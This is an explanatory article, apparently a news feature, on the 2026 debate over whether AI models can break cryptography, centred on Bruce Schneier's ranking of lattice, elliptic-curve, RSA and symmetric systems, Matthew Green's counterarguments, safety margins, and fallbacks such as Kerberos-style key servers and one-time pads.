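| Firefox | 132 | October 2024 |
| Chrome and Edge | 131 | November 2024 |
| Safari | iOS 26 and macOS 26 | September 2025 |

If an up-to-date browser fails the test, security software or a network device is probably intercepting its connections. A user at work can report this to the IT department. A phone or router that no longer receives updates will not get the new algorithms, which is another reason to replace it. Changing passwords does not fix a site's weak key exchange, because the new password is sent over the same connection.

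The same page advises website operators to use TLS 1.3, enable the hybrid, and automate certificate renewal so that they can switch quickly when post-quantum certificates arrive. Some servers have software that supports the hybrid but don't use it, because an administrator once set a list of permitted curves that overrides the newer defaults. Removing that line from the settings may be enough to enable the hybrid.

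Only vendors can do the rest. Browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust, the authorities issue new kinds of certificates, and manufacturers put new algorithms into chips. Customers can ask them to move faster. Skelly advises companies to ask every supplier in writing for its post-quantum plans and to treat the lack of a plan as a sign that the supplier isn't ready.

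## Bruce Schneier's post and the dispute over what AI can break

In the first week of December, officials urged organizations to adopt post-quantum algorithms, and the two main ones rely on lattices. A few days earlier, the security writer Bruce Schneier had named lattice systems as the easiest targets for AI. Schneier wrote *Applied Cryptography*, a popular 1990s handbook. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, he recalls a former NSA employee telling him that cryptographers there kept the book by their desks but could not cite it.

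Schneier ranked the systems in a November 30 post, *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026), a few hours before Anthropic published its papers. To his annoyance, he had "no inside knowledge", so he argued from what cryptographers already knew about their algorithms.

He also wrote that CIRG "will review any cryptanalytic results discovered by AI systems". On its website, the group offers advice on cryptanalytic advances, whoever makes them, but does not commit its members to reviewing every result. Schneier guessed from the list of members that the group expected results about public-key cryptography, and its first case that evening did concern public-key systems.

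### Safety margins

Schneier's first point was that a result can be "a bombshell to the field" and still be far from letting anyone read real traffic. Cryptographers assume that somebody will eventually find better attacks, so they build in a safety margin. AES has been a standard for 25 years, and the published attacks that are much faster than trying every key still reach only seven of AES-128's ten rounds. The other three rounds slow encryption slightly but protect against attacks nobody has invented yet.

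The lattice results fit this description almost perfectly. They changed what theorists believe about structured lattices but left ML-KEM and ML-DSA unbroken.

HAWK is a closer test of whether a security margin is large enough. The designers of HAWK-512 aimed for 128 bits of security. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, writes that Anthropic's attack lowers the estimate to at most 108 bits and, speculatively, to as little as 81. Green describes a larger loss, with the attack roughly halving the number of bits. An attacker who can do 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about ten million years for 2¹⁰⁸ steps, but four weeks for 2⁸¹. The attack therefore left either an ample margin or almost none, depending on which estimate is right.

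The withheld findings are harder to classify using Schneier's contrast between publishable results and readable traffic. If only states could carry out an attack, as Whitehouse's remarks suggest, a rich government might still read the traffic of a few chosen people, a possibility Schneier's contrast leaves out. AI Frontiers warned in September that intelligence agencies would probably keep serious results secret, so the public record would look reassuring even if somebody had a practical attack.

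Schneier had given another reason for calm in a video for an October event, transcribed in *Bruce Schneier on why encryption is important* (de Silva-Weeramuni, 2026). He said that cryptography is "generally not the weakest link" in a system, and that if the NSA wanted to read his messages, it would exploit a software flaw to put malware on his phone. He also argued that even moderately strong encryption helps because it forces eavesdroppers to pick their targets. Most of that protection would survive an attack that was very expensive for every key, but not one that became cheap after a single large investment. Neither the companies nor the governments have said how much it would cost to use the withheld findings.

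### Mathematics and muddle

Schneier's second point was that public-key systems are more exposed than symmetric ones, in which he includes hash functions. Like Cook two days earlier, he quoted the Bletchley Park codebreaker Ian Cassels, whose remark on mathematics and muddle ends with the warning that "without the muddle the mathematics can be used against you". Public-key systems contain much more mathematics and much less muddle, so Schneier considers them easier targets for "superhuman mathematical research techniques".

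A toy version of RSA shows the difference. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3. To encrypt a number, the sender cubes it, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. An eavesdropper who sees only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. A sender would get the same result by encrypting 8, the product of the two original numbers. The eavesdropper has made a valid encryption of a new message without knowing the private key or either of the original numbers.

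Real RSA software prevents this trick by mixing random data into each message before encrypting it. But nobody can remove the underlying regularity, because the private key wouldn't work without it. Designers of symmetric ciphers, by contrast, can keep adding rounds of scrambling, because they only need to ensure that someone with the key can reverse the steps.

Green made a similar distinction in July. He compared designing a symmetric cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and then burying it under cement. But mathematicians have found only a few structures suitable for public-key systems.

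The evidence from July supports them both. Claude Mythos weakened HAWK, a public-key scheme, but only modestly improved an old attack on shortened AES. Aumasson, a cryptographer, thinks the more significant result may be that the model found no stronger attack on AES. But this was a single project with one model, and the companies have since built more capable models.

The December advice also fits the second point. Moving to post-quantum cryptography replaces public-key algorithms but leaves AES in place, and the NSA still approves AES-256 for classified information. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said which kind of cryptography its findings concern.

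### Lattices, curves and factoring

Among public-key systems, Schneier considers lattice systems easier targets than RSA and Diffie-Hellman, with elliptic curves "somewhere in the middle". He bases this ranking on how long people have studied the underlying problems. Diffie-Hellman and RSA date from 1976 and 1977, elliptic-curve cryptography from 1985, and Learning with Errors from 2005.

He quotes Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, on the older end of the ranking. Marlinspike thinks language models make new discoveries partly because they know more specialties than any one person and can connect them. But factoring is so simple to state that mathematicians in every field know it, people have studied it for centuries, and for decades cryptography has given them a strong reason to look for shortcuts. A mathematician who made a relevant advance in an unrelated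 specialty would probably have thought "oh, factoring!" already, so few useful connections should remain for a model to find.

Marlinspike says he is "very much not a mathematician", but his argument explains the HAWK result well, since HAWK was new and had received little review. It explains some of the autumn's other results less well. Matrix multiplication is as easy to explain as factoring, every computer scientist knows it, and a faster method would be valuable. Researchers had worked on it since the 1960s, yet OpenAI found a better method than anyone expected. Either even this famous problem had neglected connections to other fields, or the models can do more than connect fields.

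In doubting RSA, Green questions whether enough people have looked for a weakness. He and Marlinspike could both be right about the facts, since thousands of mathematicians might recognize a connection with factoring while very few spend years looking for one. If so, a model that can search for months would have an advantage even on the oldest problems.

The NSA's warning came within three days and was hard to reconcile with the ranking. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the agency's advice to move quickly to post-quantum algorithms "surprised" him. Those algorithms are newer and less studied, so he would have expected AI to threaten them more than the systems they replace.

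He found a likely answer in the NSA's list of unapproved algorithms. Like Valsorda, whom he quoted at length, he took it to imply a weakness in elliptic curves. He thought this weakness "almost certainly" did not expose working systems but significantly reduced the security of the key sizes in use. When he later added his anonymous source's report about P-256, he wrote that other systems were "safe (for now)". He did not know the details and stressed that they mattered.

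If Schneier's source is right, the models have found problems in a system from the middle of his ranking but not in the standardized lattice systems, which he thought easier to attack. This would be evidence against his ranking, but not decisive evidence, because he was comparing how hard the systems are to attack, and what the models find first also depends on which systems the companies have them study and for how long. Neither company has published that information. An older system also has more published techniques for a model to combine, and Claude Mythos weakened HAWK by combining known techniques.

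A weakness in RSA would count against Schneier's ranking more than one in elliptic curves, because he put RSA among the hardest targets. A weakness in a lattice system that NIST never standardized would support his ranking. The companies have ruled out only NIST's post-quantum standards. Until they name the affected algorithms, his ranking remains a reasonable guess, with one piece of evidence against it.

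### Living without public-key cryptography

Schneier wrote in his fourth point, "We've been here before", and reprinted part of an essay from 2018, when people feared that quantum computers would destroy public-key cryptography. He agreed that this would be "a huge blow to security", but thought society could adapt as long as symmetric cryptography survived.

His first example was Kerberos, a system from the 1980s. Each user and service shares a secret key with a central server. When a user wants to reach a printer, the server creates a session key and encrypts two copies of it, one that only the user can open and one that only the printer can. This requires no public keys. A million users would need about 500 billion keys if every pair shared a separate one, but with a central server they need only a million. In GSM mobile networks, the phone company and the SIM card similarly share a secret,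 which they use to identify the phone and encrypt its calls.

The server in such a system can read everything, and so can a thief who copies its keys. Schneier suggested spreading the trust over several servers. Two people who want to talk could each receive one piece of their session key from each of five servers and combine the pieces. If they need all five, a spy who controls four servers still learns nothing about the key, but a single broken server stops the conversation. With a different method, called secret sharing, any three pieces could be enough. Two servers could then fail without stopping the conversation, but three dishonest ones could read the messages.

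Users would still need a first secret to share with the servers. Schneier imagined them collecting it in person, perhaps at the shop that sells the phone. The phone could then help set up keys for a computer, he suggested. He emphasized that he was only showing that there were many possibilities, not designing a system.

These designs would lose some of what people have now, including much of what cryptographers call forward secrecy, which means that stealing a long-term key does not expose old conversations. In a simple Kerberos-style system, a spy could record traffic for years, steal the server's keys and then read all of it. Schneier wrote that forward secrecy would become weaker and "far more complex". Digital signatures would fare better, because schemes such as SPHINCS+ need only a good hash function. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo coined the term "Minicrypt" for a world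 with secure hash functions but no public-key encryption. Green mentioned it in July as one of the bad outcomes.

Nobody needed these fallbacks in December. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) called the news "a big deal, but not the end of the world", because better algorithms already exist. They urged industry to deploy those algorithms quickly. In his essay, Schneier discusses whether society could adapt but says little about how long that would take. A hospital that needs ten years to replace its equipment would be exposed for most of that time.

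The essay then imagines aliens arriving with mathematics that could break all our encryption algorithms, including symmetric ones. In 2018 Schneier called this possibility "ridiculous". A worried designer could give AES a 512-bit key and 128 rounds, about nine times as many rounds as AES-256 has. Schneier could not imagine mathematics that would defeat that version.

If it happened anyway, people could still use the one-time pad. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length, and both sides then destroy the key. Mathematics cannot break this, because every possible message of that length is equally consistent with what the eavesdropper sees. But a one-gigabyte file needs a gigabyte of secret key, delivered safely in advance, so one-time pads suit only a few specialized uses.

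### Green's case and Schneier's reply

By October 2026, people were seriously discussing something like the aliens. Green had written several posts, which Schneier calls "rather pessimistic", about how AI might become far better than people at breaking both symmetric and public-key ciphers.

Part of Green's argument goes back to July. Confidence in public-key systems rests on the failure of human experts to break them, but there have never been many experts, and each can work on only a few problems. A model can apply all the known techniques to one system after another, much more thoroughly than people have done, which was enough to find the weakness in HAWK. Green also had measurable evidence that the models had improved over the previous five months on problems he had given them himself, and he saw no sign of a limit. If he is right, the decades without a successful attack partly reflect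 how little effort people were able to put in, and they are a poor guide to what happens when that effort grows a thousandfold.

In July, Schneier was less pessimistic about symmetric ciphers. He thought they would probably survive even if far more intelligence were applied to attacking them, unless AI developed entirely new techniques, and he hoped that AI would then help design stronger ones. He also thought the timing was fortunate, because organizations were already replacing their public-key algorithms and could learn which replacements were bad before adopting them. By Schneier's account, the October posts extended the pessimism to symmetric ciphers.

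Schneier answered on October 14 in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026), a post of a few sentences. He was more optimistic than Green because he had "stronger faith in the over-engineering cryptographers tend to do", and he was trying to write up his reasons in more detail. A commenter, Study4Pass, asked whether the safety margin from over-engineering protects only against gradual improvements or also against a completely new idea, and pointed out that human codebreaking has often advanced in jumps.

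The answer depends on how the work required for the new attack grows as keys get longer. In June, Schneier explained that the mathematics of encryption greatly favors the defender, because adding one bit to a key barely increases the defender's work but doubles the attacker's. This is true as long as the best attack takes exponential time, as the one on HAWK does.

Suppose instead that somebody found a way to factor an n-bit number in about n³ steps. Doubling the length of an RSA key would then multiply the attacker's work by only eight. It would also make decryption up to eight times slower for the key's owner, so longer keys would give the defender no advantage. No ordinary safety margin protects against such a discovery. Schneier's optimism is therefore much better founded for AES than for public-key systems, because designers can add rounds to AES with little extra computation and nobody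 has found a mathematical structure in it to exploit. He partly concedes this in his second point.

In December, seven weeks after Schneier's reply, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, which helps Green's case somewhat. Mowshowitz concluded that current systems are less secure than people expected and won't stay secure as long. Schneier could reply that the margin has worked if an attack still costs so much that hardly anyone can afford it, but the public has no figures to check this. He and Green seem to disagree most about symmetric ciphers, where no result has gone much beyond the July attack on seven-round AES.

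Schneier's assessment had already changed considerably since early summer. On June 2 he published the statement that "AI isn't advancing cryptography". The attack on HAWK followed eight weeks later. Anthropic had found it while testing its model on CryptanalysisBench, a new set of codebreaking problems. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) called these results early but "definitely something to watch". By December 3 he thought the matter "real and important" because the NSA does not issue such warnings lightly, though he considered the more panicked reactions unjustified. Three days later, Felix Contreras interviewed him on NPR about the growing concern over standard encryption, in *Worries swirl that encryption could be compromised. How urgent is the problem?* (Contreras, Aslam and Levitt, 2026).

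In the December 3 post, Schneier also linked to a report that OpenAI was telling its AI researchers to stop doing cryptography. He expected the restriction to help only "for a few months, until the open-source models catch up". If he is right, outsiders could start finding similar weaknesses around the time Chrome stops trusting P-256 keys from certificate authorities in March 2027, and perhaps before Anthropic and OpenAI have finished moving their own systems. Two days after the post, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly defended testing models on cryptography as a way to give defenders time.
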